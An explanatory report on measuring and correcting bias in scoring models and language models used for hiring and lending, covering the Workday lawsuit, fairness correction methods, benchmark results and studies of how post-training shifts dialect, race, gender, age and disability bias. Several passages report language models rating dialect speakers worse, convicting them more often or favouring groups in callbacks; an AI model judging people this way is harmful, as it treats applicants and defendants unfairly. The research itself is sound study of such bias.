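These measurement questions arise in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of applicants. They allege that Workday trains its hiring tools on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

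On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Calculating an adverse impact ratio for older applicants requires data on age.

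Workday also says that each employer configures the features and makes its own decisions. Selection rates can therefore differ between employers, and combining their data can create a gap that none of them has. For example, one employer might select 50% of applicants from each group and another 10%. If 80 of 100 people in Group A and 20 of 100 in Group B apply to the stricter employer, and the rest apply to the other, the combined selection rates are 18% and 42%. The ratio is 0.43, although it is 1 at each employer. Combining the data can also hide gaps at individual employers that run in opposite directions.

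Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday's customers made only about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024, according to figures the plaintiffs cite. Most applications would fail with or without a biased tool, so these accounts are weak evidence either way. A more informative test would compare selection rates by group, for similar jobs, at employers with and without the feature.

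The court has not ruled on these arguments. It will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

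## Correcting scoring models built from records

The simplest way to correct a scoring model is to delete the column for race or sex before fitting it. That rules out direct discrimination but not proxy bias. Suppose 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in one postcode, and a lender's model approves everyone from that postcode and nobody else. It approves 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B, even though group was not one of its inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call inputs like this postcode redundant encodings of the protected attribute. Deleting the column also makes the problem harder to detect, because the lender can no longer compare approval rates by group.

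Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training records in seven datasets, then tested the resulting models on undamaged records to see which flaws do the most harm. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, changed some or all of its positive labels to negative, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. Missing records did less harm than researchers usually assume, while biased labels combined with proxies could do far more. This makes sense because a model can reproduce a bias against one group only if its inputs help it tell the groups apart, and without proxies it would penalize everyone equally.

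### Reweighting past records

Reweighting changes how much each record counts during fitting. In the version that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed, each record gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if group and outcome were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually do. For example, a lender has records of 100 past applicants, 60 in Group A and 40 in Group B. It approved half of them, 40 from Group A and 10 from Group B.

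| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Group A, rejected | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, approved | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 2.0 | 20 |
| Group B, rejected | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |

The approval rates in the original records are 67% and 25%. In the weighted records, both are 50%.

The developer needs to know each past applicant's group, but the finished model doesn't require a new applicant's group. Equal approval rates in the weighted records don't guarantee equal approval rates in the model's decisions. If income predicts approval within each group, and Group A has higher incomes, the model will still approve a larger share of Group A.

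Reweighting also can't identify the people the lender wrongly rejected. The 10 approved members of Group B now count as 20, but if the lender approved only exceptional applicants from that group, the model still has no examples of ordinary applicants who deserved approval. If the lender approved nobody from Group B, the formula divides by zero.

### Removing or adjusting proxies

Lenders more often change a model's inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test and correct their models. Many lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists and exclude the red ones. If a model still has a large gap between groups, most use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input at a time, refit the model and check whether the gap has narrowed. This works badly when several inputs carry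 the same information. If postcode and surname both reveal an applicant's group, removing one may not narrow the gap because the other is still in the model.

Removing an input also discards whatever it reveals about repayment. Sharma therefore proposes adjusting a proxy by adding a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other inputs. Training chooses the corrections that minimise

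(proxy strength)² + λ × average squared correction

Proxy strength is the highest share of group members in any range of the adjusted input. A larger λ makes the corrections smaller. The developer needs group membership data to train the adjustment but not to apply it.

Sharma tested the method on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Education was a weak proxy for membership of the census category "some other race", which made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of people without a high-school diploma. The last column shows how much the education field adds to the income model's AUC, which measures how well the model ranks high earners above low earners.

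| Education field | Highest group share in any range | AUC gained over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjustment at λ = 0.05 removed most of the field's link with the group and kept 77% of its predictive value. But the correction depends only on inputs that the income model also receives, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction and recover the original field. The adjusted field reveals less by itself, but the inputs together may reveal as much as before. Sharma acknowledges that several fields can jointly reveal a group, and reports proxy strength and model accuracy but not changes in selection rates. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

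### Adversarial and constrained training

Adversarial training fits two models together. The first predicts the outcome, and the second, called the adversary, tries to guess the person's group from that prediction. In simplified form, the first model minimises

prediction error − α × adversary's error

so it does best when its predictions are accurate but reveal little about the group. The weight α sets how much the second goal matters. If the adversary sees only the prediction, the method pushes towards equal selection rates. If it also sees the true outcome, the method pushes towards equal error rates.

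Constrained training directly limits how much a model's results can differ between groups. For example, a developer might require that the approval rates of qualified applicants differ by no more than 5 percentage points between groups. The algorithm adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and increases the penalty until the model complies.

Both methods need group membership for the training records, but the finished model can work without it, in which case it has to narrow the gap through proxies. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that the most accurate prediction with equal distributions across groups implicitly infers each person's group from the other inputs. In the postcode example, a model could raise Group B's approval rate by adding points for applicants from other postcodes. This would also help members of Group A in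 those postcodes, but not members of Group B in the favoured postcode.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro keep the model unchanged and adjust the score an applicant needs for approval. They define two goals. "Equal opportunity" requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in each group. "Equalised odds" also requires this for people who would default, so it equalises both error rates across groups.

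Suppose a cut-off of 600 approves 80% of the good borrowers in Group A but only 60% of those in Group B. Lowering Group B's cut-off to 560 might raise the share of good borrowers approved there to 80%, which achieves equal opportunity. But the lender may then approve 30% of future defaulters in Group B, compared with 20% in Group A, because the score separates good and bad borrowers less well in Group B.

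To achieve equalised odds as well, the lender has to make worse decisions in Group A. It could ignore the scores of one in six applicants from Group A and approve 80% of those applicants by lottery. It would still approve 80% of good borrowers in Group A, but its approval rate for defaulters would rise to 5/6 × 20% + 1/6 × 80% = 30%. Hardt and colleagues use a less wasteful version, which randomises only between two cut-offs. They see an advantage in holding the lender's results to the level of the group with the worst predictions, because this gives the lender a reason to improve those predictions. That may be true over time, but in the meantime the lender decides some people's loans by lottery.

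In a case study with FICO credit scores, a single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and equal approval rates 69.8%.

To set the thresholds, the lender needs the scores, outcomes and groups of past applicants. It doesn't need the other inputs or a new model, so it can apply the method to a score bought from another company. But it must know each new applicant's group.

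The method also does not show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics. In one, the best score relies on a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages someone speaks at home. In the other, it relies on income, which directly affects repayment. No test based only on scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish the two cases, so the method applies the same correction to both.

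### What large comparisons found

Researchers have often assumed that such a simple method is worse than changing the training. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), methods that intervene during training typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested the assumption that the simple method is worse, using 11,000 models on six datasets. Their main experiments used five sets of US census records with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. On each set, they trained 50 models for each of 20 methods (1,000 in total) to predict outcomes such as income or employment, and measured gaps in error rates between four racial groups.

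A direct comparison would be misleading because the methods start from models of different quality and stop at different gaps. Cruz and Hardt dealt with this in four steps:

1. For every model, they chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing".
2. They picked the model that was most accurate after this step.
3. They reset that model's group thresholds to give the highest accuracy possible at each permitted gap in error rates, starting from zero.
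4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new records.

On every dataset, setting thresholds on that one model matched or beat every other method at every size of gap, within the margin of error. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. But those methods helped by producing better scores, and some used far more computing power, with one taking about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

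This is strong evidence for using thresholds when the goal is equal error rates, the data are tables and the lender is allowed to use each applicant's group. It fits a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, who proved that if the original scores are close to the best possible, the best thresholds on them give decisions close to the best possible fair ones. The experiments did not cover text or images, where scores may be further from the best possible.

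Newer benchmarks show more mixed results. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight correction methods on three datasets, averaging the results over four kinds of model. The table shows five rows from two of its tasks, predicting income above $50,000 and predicting whether a defendant will stay out of trouble. The gaps are between men and women, in percentage points. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model selects.

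| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: selection gap | Income: true positive gap | Reoffending: accuracy | Reoffending: selection gap | Reoffending: true positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6% | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Strip group-related parts of inputs | 84.4% | 13.3 | 12.0 | 65.2% | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 | 26.9 |
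| Equalised-odds adjustment | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Change borderline decisions | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 | 64.7% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the selection gap for income but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. For reoffending, it widened both gaps. The income result probably reflects the conflict between these fairness measures. In a version of the income data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 31% of men but 11% of women had high incomes. A model that selects men and women at nearly the same rate will therefore tend to identify a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

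The equalised-odds adjustment lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. But it came closer to equal error rates than the other methods in the table, and allowing a larger gap in error rates would have lost less accuracy. Li and colleagues also say it changes the model's yes-or-no decisions, which contain less information than the scores. Cruz and Hardt avoided the reoffending data because of serious errors in their collection.

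Li and colleagues also used language models as scorers by turning each row into text and adding 16 past cases to the prompt. The older kinds of model were 11% more accurate on average and had 48% smaller selection gaps. Stronger language models such as GPT-5 did not reverse the result on the income data. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training records helped, but did not make it significantly fairer than the older models.

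*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined who gained and who lost under eight methods, which average gaps don't show. Each cell below gives the average rate for the advantaged group, then the disadvantaged group, across 32 combinations of task and model.

| Method | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% / 34.8% | 70.4% / 60.5% | 33.4% / 22.9% |
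| Reweighting | 44.6% / 38.5% | 64.6% / 66.1% | 29.1% / 26.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% / 35.4% | 65.4% / 64.9% | 33.4% / 23.5% |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | 46.5% / 39.2% | 66.0% / 63.1% | 32.3% / 28.7% |

Reweighting cut the average selection gap from 14 points to 6 by selecting more of the disadvantaged group and fewer of the advantaged one. Adversarial training narrowed the gap mostly by selecting fewer of the advantaged group. Across all eight methods, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of cases and the advantaged group's fell in 52%.

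Chen, Li and colleagues also tried applying a correction only to the disadvantaged group, which preserved the advantaged group's results. Accuracy was about the same as when the correction was applied to everyone, and the overall selection rate was only 1 point higher on average. This approach could suit a lender that can make more loans. An employer with ten vacancies can't avoid the trade-off this way, because hiring one more person from one group means hiring one fewer from another.

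### When the prediction target is the proxy

The corrections described so far mostly accept the recorded outcome as the right thing to predict. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a case where it was not. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for their need for care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores, although it did not use race as an input.

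Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the first will cost $10,000 next year and the second will cost $7,000 because of fewer doctor visits. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 will exclude the second patient even if its forecasts are perfect. Equalising error rates would not help, because forecasts that match the recorded costs have no errors to equalise.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the bias fell sharply when they changed the target to include measures of health. The correction worked because the hospital had information that showed who was ill more accurately than cost did. But a count of diagnosed conditions would miss some illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Employers can similarly predict job performance rather than past recruiters' choices, although managers' performance ratings can also be biased.

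### When group membership has to be guessed

Many organisations don't know which groups their applicants belong to. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), EU data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnic origin and religion, and under US credit rules lenders are expected to treat people fairly without collecting their race or sex. The US restriction on collecting this data has an exception for mortgages.

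US lenders commonly estimate race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 1 to 1. If Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

Errors in these estimates distort the measured gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B, the groups are the same size, and the estimate misclassifies 20% of each group. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Errors can also make the gap look larger than it is. If BISG tends to misclassify Black applicants who live in wealthy, mostly White areas, and the lender approves those applicants more often than other Black applicants,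 the measured approval rate for Black applicants will be too low.

In an example from Sharma, the same kind of error makes a group appear to be only 86% of the people in a range of values when it is actually 95%. BISG is especially unsuitable for testing whether postcode is a proxy for race, because its estimate of race already uses the address.

Reweighting and adversarial training can use estimated groups for past records, though the errors weaken the correction. Separate thresholds are more vulnerable because anyone in the wrong group gets the wrong cut-off. Generali Lince and colleagues report that guessing a person's group and then applying a group correction generally fails to equalise predictions. Their own method, FAUST, avoids sorting people into groups. It calculates how typical someone's inputs are of each group:

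Δ = P(group 1 | inputs) ÷ P(group 1) − P(group 2 | inputs) ÷ P(group 2)

FAUST then uses Δ and the original prediction to bring the two groups' predictions closer together while changing them as little as possible. One version partly corrects everyone's predictions, while another fully corrects some people's predictions and leaves the rest unchanged. The method matched or beat earlier ones on data about law students and crime. However, it handles only two groups, and to estimate Δ, the developer still needs a sample of people whose groups are known.

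### Accuracy costs, changing populations and legal limits

Several corrections in the benchmarks lowered accuracy by less than one point, but many lenders will not accept even that. Black and colleagues interviewed people who described modellers rejecting any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One interviewee objected that the same lenders let a model's performance drop by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. Executives can also overrule the fair lending team and accept the legal risk.

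Some of the measured loss in accuracy may not be real. If the labels reflect biased decisions, a model that corrects the bias will match them less often and appear less accurate. This argument is weaker for loans, where the label records whether someone repaid. Approving people who then default costs the lender money and can damage the borrowers' credit.

A correction can also stop working when the population changes. Suppose a lender's thresholds approve 80% of good borrowers and 30% of future defaulters in each group. If half of Group B would repay, the lender approves 55% of that group. If a recession reduces the share who would repay to 30%, it approves only 45%. The two groups' error rates are still equal, but if Group A's finances did not change, Group B's approval rate has fallen relative to Group A's. If Group B's new applicants also have short credit histories that make good borrowers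 look risky, the error rates will become unequal too.

Measured bias also depends on the population used for testing. Li and colleagues tested language models on income data with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of high and low earners. On a sample with the natural mix, the average selection gap was 138% larger and the true positive gap was 50% larger. A lender should therefore test a correction on its own recent applicants and repeat the test as the applicant pool changes.

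Many lenders avoid separate thresholds, reweighting and adversarial training. The main legal obstacle in the US is that using race to correct a model may itself count as disparate treatment. Separate thresholds carry the most obvious risk because they openly apply different standards to different groups. The other two methods use group membership only during development, but Sharma notes that the law on this is not settled.

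Some lenders go further and keep group data from their modellers. A separate team tests for gaps and may tell the modellers to change something without showing them the analysis. One institution lets modellers use a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can run it so they can't use it to infer race. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best. This method uses group data only to compare finished models, and gives the lender many more options than removing one input at a time.

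Lenders may have less reason to search for such models now that the federal credit rule no longer covers disparate impact. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that regular inspections by regulators motivated this work more than private lawsuits did. The underlying statute may still prohibit disparate impact despite the rule change, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it does.

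## What post-training changes in language models that judge people

A language model that screens CVs has usually been post-trained for general conversation, whereas a lender can correct a scoring model for a single decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Much of the language model's treatment of different groups is therefore a side effect of its post-training. Researchers study this side effect by comparing models from before and after post-training, or from different years. Some have also trained models specifically to reduce bias.

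### Stereotypes about a named group and about a dialect

The best-known evidence comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The researchers used matched-guise probing to ask models what kind of person would write a tweet in African American English or in Standard American English. Separately, they asked the models about African Americans explicitly.

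A comparison of GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was, tests what that training changes. Favourability in the table is how positively people rate the top five words, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top words, group named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
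| Top words, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability, group named | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between overt and covert bias widened only because overt bias fell. Covert bias also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the tested models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English.

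Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. A more cautious interpretation is that the people giving feedback penalised insults about a named group and had no reason to think about dialect. GPT-3.5 was also a newer model, so feedback may not explain the whole change. The comparison was small and could have missed a modest change in covert stereotypes.

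*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same model, Llama 3 70B, before and after post-training. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with words like "revolver" and "white" with words like "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. Post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where 50% would be neutral, it raised them from 64.1% to 91.4%.

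Sun and colleagues found signs that the post-trained model treats "black" in the implicit prompts as a colour, so what it learned about avoiding racial bias doesn't apply. But if so, pairing "black" with "revolver" may reveal little about how the model judges people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure was 38.5%, below neutral.

### Naming the dialect and comparing texts side by side

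Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, dispute that post-training has dealt with overt bias. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models saw the two versions in each pair either separately or in one prompt. In the overt condition, the prompt also stated each tweet's dialect.

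Comparing the tweets side by side generally widened the gaps. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by an average of 52%. On average, it rated the standard tweets 2.5 for sophistication and the dialect tweets 1.6, though it rated both about 3.0 for determination. This matters for hiring because employers often ask a model to rank candidates rather than rate them one at a time.

Naming the dialect in the prompt further widened the gaps in side-by-side tests for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, but in isolated tests DeepSeek-V3 and Llama showed somewhat less bias when it was named. The evidence that overt bias matches or exceeds covert bias therefore comes mainly from the side-by-side tests.

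The disagreement with Hofmann and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two teams tested different things.

| | Hofmann and colleagues | Kondapally and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overt test | Names African Americans, without a sample of text | Gives the tweet and names its dialect |
| What the model judges | The speaker | The content of the tweet |
| Measure | Probabilities of adjectives | Ratings on 12 fixed traits |
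| Models | GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Three newer models, all post-trained |

The first row probably matters most. A labelled dialect tweet still contains the dialect, so the second team's overt test includes the covert cue too. A model could praise African Americans when asked about them and still give a low rating to a tweet labelled as African American English. The second study also tested no models from before post-training, so it shows that bias remains but not whether post-training increased or reduced it.

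Some of the measured gap may come from writing style. In one pair, the dialect version ends with "nite nite" and the standard version with "Night night". The dialect version scored 5 for incoherence and the standard version scored 2. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general dislike of non-standard writing could explain their results and concluded that it could not. That explanation is harder to rule out when the model rates how articulate the text itself is.

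Llama's results are also less reliable than the others. It refused about 40% of the prompts when tweets were shown in isolation but 11% when they were shown side by side. The researchers excluded refusals, so the two formats cover different tweets.

### A hiring audit of 14 models

Hiring decisions are a more direct test than word associations. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs. They made four pairs of applicants for each posting, or 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview (a "callback"). For 13 of the models, they also compared 48,048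 pairs with male and female names.

The table shows gaps in percentage points. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. An asterisk marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Callback rate | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
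| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

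GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The results for Gemini and Grok are weak because neither would remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

Most of the gaps are small. GPT-3.5-turbo made the same decision about both applicants in 94% of pairs. But because it accepted nearly everyone, its 2-point gap means it rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest relative gap. It gave men about 22 callbacks per 100 applications and women about 28, a ratio of 0.79, the only one in the table that would fail the four-fifths guideline.

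Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large US employers. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) puts the gap in that experiment at 2.1 points, which would make it about equal to the model's. The employers also called back a much smaller share of applicants, so their gap was larger in relative terms.

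### Did post-training cause the reversal?

The audit by Gao and colleagues can't establish what they suggest, which is that the first model reproduced a pro-White pattern from its pretraining data and later post-training reversed it. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, so the trend depends on it being typical of its time. OpenAI had also trained it with human feedback, so the difference is at most between older and newer kinds of post-training.

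Model size and pretraining data changed over the same period. The two Llama models came out four months apart, but the smaller one has the largest pro-Black gap and the larger one has almost none. The researchers used a single prompt. They also turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering. In the Texas audit by Gaebler and colleagues, which also used GPT-3.5, women and minority applicants got slightly higher ratings, so even the direction of the bias may depend on the task.

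*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides a better test by comparing ten post-trained models with their base versions. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. The CVs stated race, gender and disability outright, so this tests direct discrimination, whereas Gao and colleagues tested names as a proxy. The table shows the effect of each characteristic on a candidate's odds of selection, calculated from the changes the paper reports.

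| Candidate | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Female rather than male | +3% | +13% |
| Black rather than White | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −3% | −8% |

This is good evidence that post-training can push hiring decisions towards women and Black candidates. The base models already leaned slightly in the same direction, so it does not support the claim that post-training reversed their bias. A pro-White bias from pretraining data should have appeared here, unless it appears only when names signal race.

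The word "amplifies" in the title also needs context, because base models chose almost at random and post-training made them respond far more to everything in the CV. The weights on gender and race became about five times as large, and the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women and Black candidates grew by only about 10–50%, and the disability penalty shrank. The post-trained model still penalizes disabled applicants more in absolute terms, but the figures fit a general increase in sensitivity better than a new prejudice against disabled people.

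Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference between groups comes from the training examples. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the one model family they tested with fully open training data, conversations that advocate equal treatment of disabled people are 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This is a plausible cause, but nobody tested it by retraining the model with more conversations about disability.

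Age is another exception. Bone and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of ten models, using names to signal race and gender and graduation dates to signal age. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. In Olmo, the change came from supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that most improved the model's ability to match applicants' skills to the job. Post-trained models also agreed with one another more often, which raised the share of applicants they consistently rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Fewer people would therefore benefit from applying to another employer that uses a different model.

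Post-training can also change how a model treats a group on average without changing which stereotypes it applies where. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined the gender that models give to people in stories about different jobs. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. With the last increase, the chance of a female character would rise from 10% to 26% in one job and from 50% to 76% in another, so the model would still associate the second job with women much more than the first. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar result for expertise. Instruction tuning generally raised scores but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

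### Training both dialects towards the same score

If general post-training leaves dialect bias in place, developers can train against it directly. Kondapally and colleagues tried counterfactual fairness fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The original model rates the standard version of each tweet in isolation.
2. Those ratings become the training answers for both the standard and the dialect version.
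3. Fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added weights until the model's ratings match these answers.

If the original model rates the standard English version of a tweet 4 for articulation and the dialect version 2, the model is trained to rate both 4. The researchers chose the ratings of the standard English versions because they were less negative, not because they consider standard English the norm.

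The standardised gap between dialects became smaller for some traits and larger for others on tweets outside the training set. The table groups the traits by the direction of this change.

| Change after fine-tuning | Traits |
|---|---|
| Smaller in isolation, larger side by side | Laziness, unsophistication, incoherence, stupidity, calmness, politeness |
| Larger in isolation, smaller side by side | Determination, sophistication, rudeness, aggression |
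| Larger in both | Intelligence, articulation |
| Smaller in both | None |

The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. The table follows the paper's detailed results, which list three of the six traits in the first row. The other three are inferred from the paper's statement that half the traits improved in isolation. On this reading, no trait improved in both formats. That is a poor result for an employer who wants to rank candidates, though not surprising, since the training contained only isolated ratings.

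Some of the apparent failures may come from the measure. The standardised gap is

average difference between the two ratings ÷ standard deviation of the differences

The standardised gap is the average difference in ratings divided by their standard deviation, so it can grow when fine-tuning makes a model's ratings more consistent. If the average difference falls from 0.4 to 0.3 points while the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the standardised gap rises from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the model treats the dialects more alike. This could easily have happened with Llama, because its original ratings were very inconsistent. Its refusal rate for tweets shown in isolation also fell from about 40% to between 3% and 5%, so the later test includes many tweets that the original model would not rate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to rely on this method, but it doesn't show that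 the method made bias worse.

### Does unlearning stereotypes improve later decisions?

Another approach is to weaken a stereotype in the model before anyone trains it for a particular decision. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Their method, FACU, minimises

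λ₁ log p(stereotype) − λ₂ log p(opposite) + λ₃ [p(stereotype) − p(opposite)]² + λ₄ KL

The first two terms make the stereotyped answer less probable and the opposite answer more probable. The third reduces the gap between the two probabilities, and the KL term penalises changes to the model's replies to neutral prompts. The table gives the probability of the stereotyped answer on new questions. A value of 50% is balanced.

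| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 81% | 71% |
| DPO | 76% | 77% | 69% |
| Unlearning without the third term | 70% | 0% | 1% |
| FACU | 53% | 45% | 49% |

Without the third term, two of the models swapped one stereotype for its opposite. DPO, which trained the models to prefer the answer that contradicts the stereotype, had little effect.

Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from written descriptions of people. Starting from the FACU version improved 23 of 27 fairness measurements, with no significant change in accuracy, but many of the improvements were tiny. On the income data, the gap between men and women in positive predictions started at 31 to 34 points and fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. On the credit data, Llama's gap more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 points. Correcting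 the stereotype almost completely therefore did little to make the later predictions fairer, probably because the records used in the later training also contain gaps between groups.

FACU worked better on the employment data when the researchers also added a copy of every training record with the gender changed. They tested this in a setting where each language model only converted descriptions into numbers for a simple classifier. FACU alone reduced the selection gap from 7–8 points to 5–7, and the extra records alone reduced it to 6–8. Together they reduced it to about 1.5 points with all three language models. On the income data, the combination again made little difference.

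These descriptions stated each person's sex, so the experiments can't separate direct discrimination from proxy bias. A model that no longer links "women" with unpaid loans could still penalise part-time work or a career break.

### How reward models can put bias back in

Later stages of post-training can undo a correction made earlier. In many of these stages, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the language model's answers. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, reinforcement learning will make the language model less likely to produce them, even if nobody intended this.

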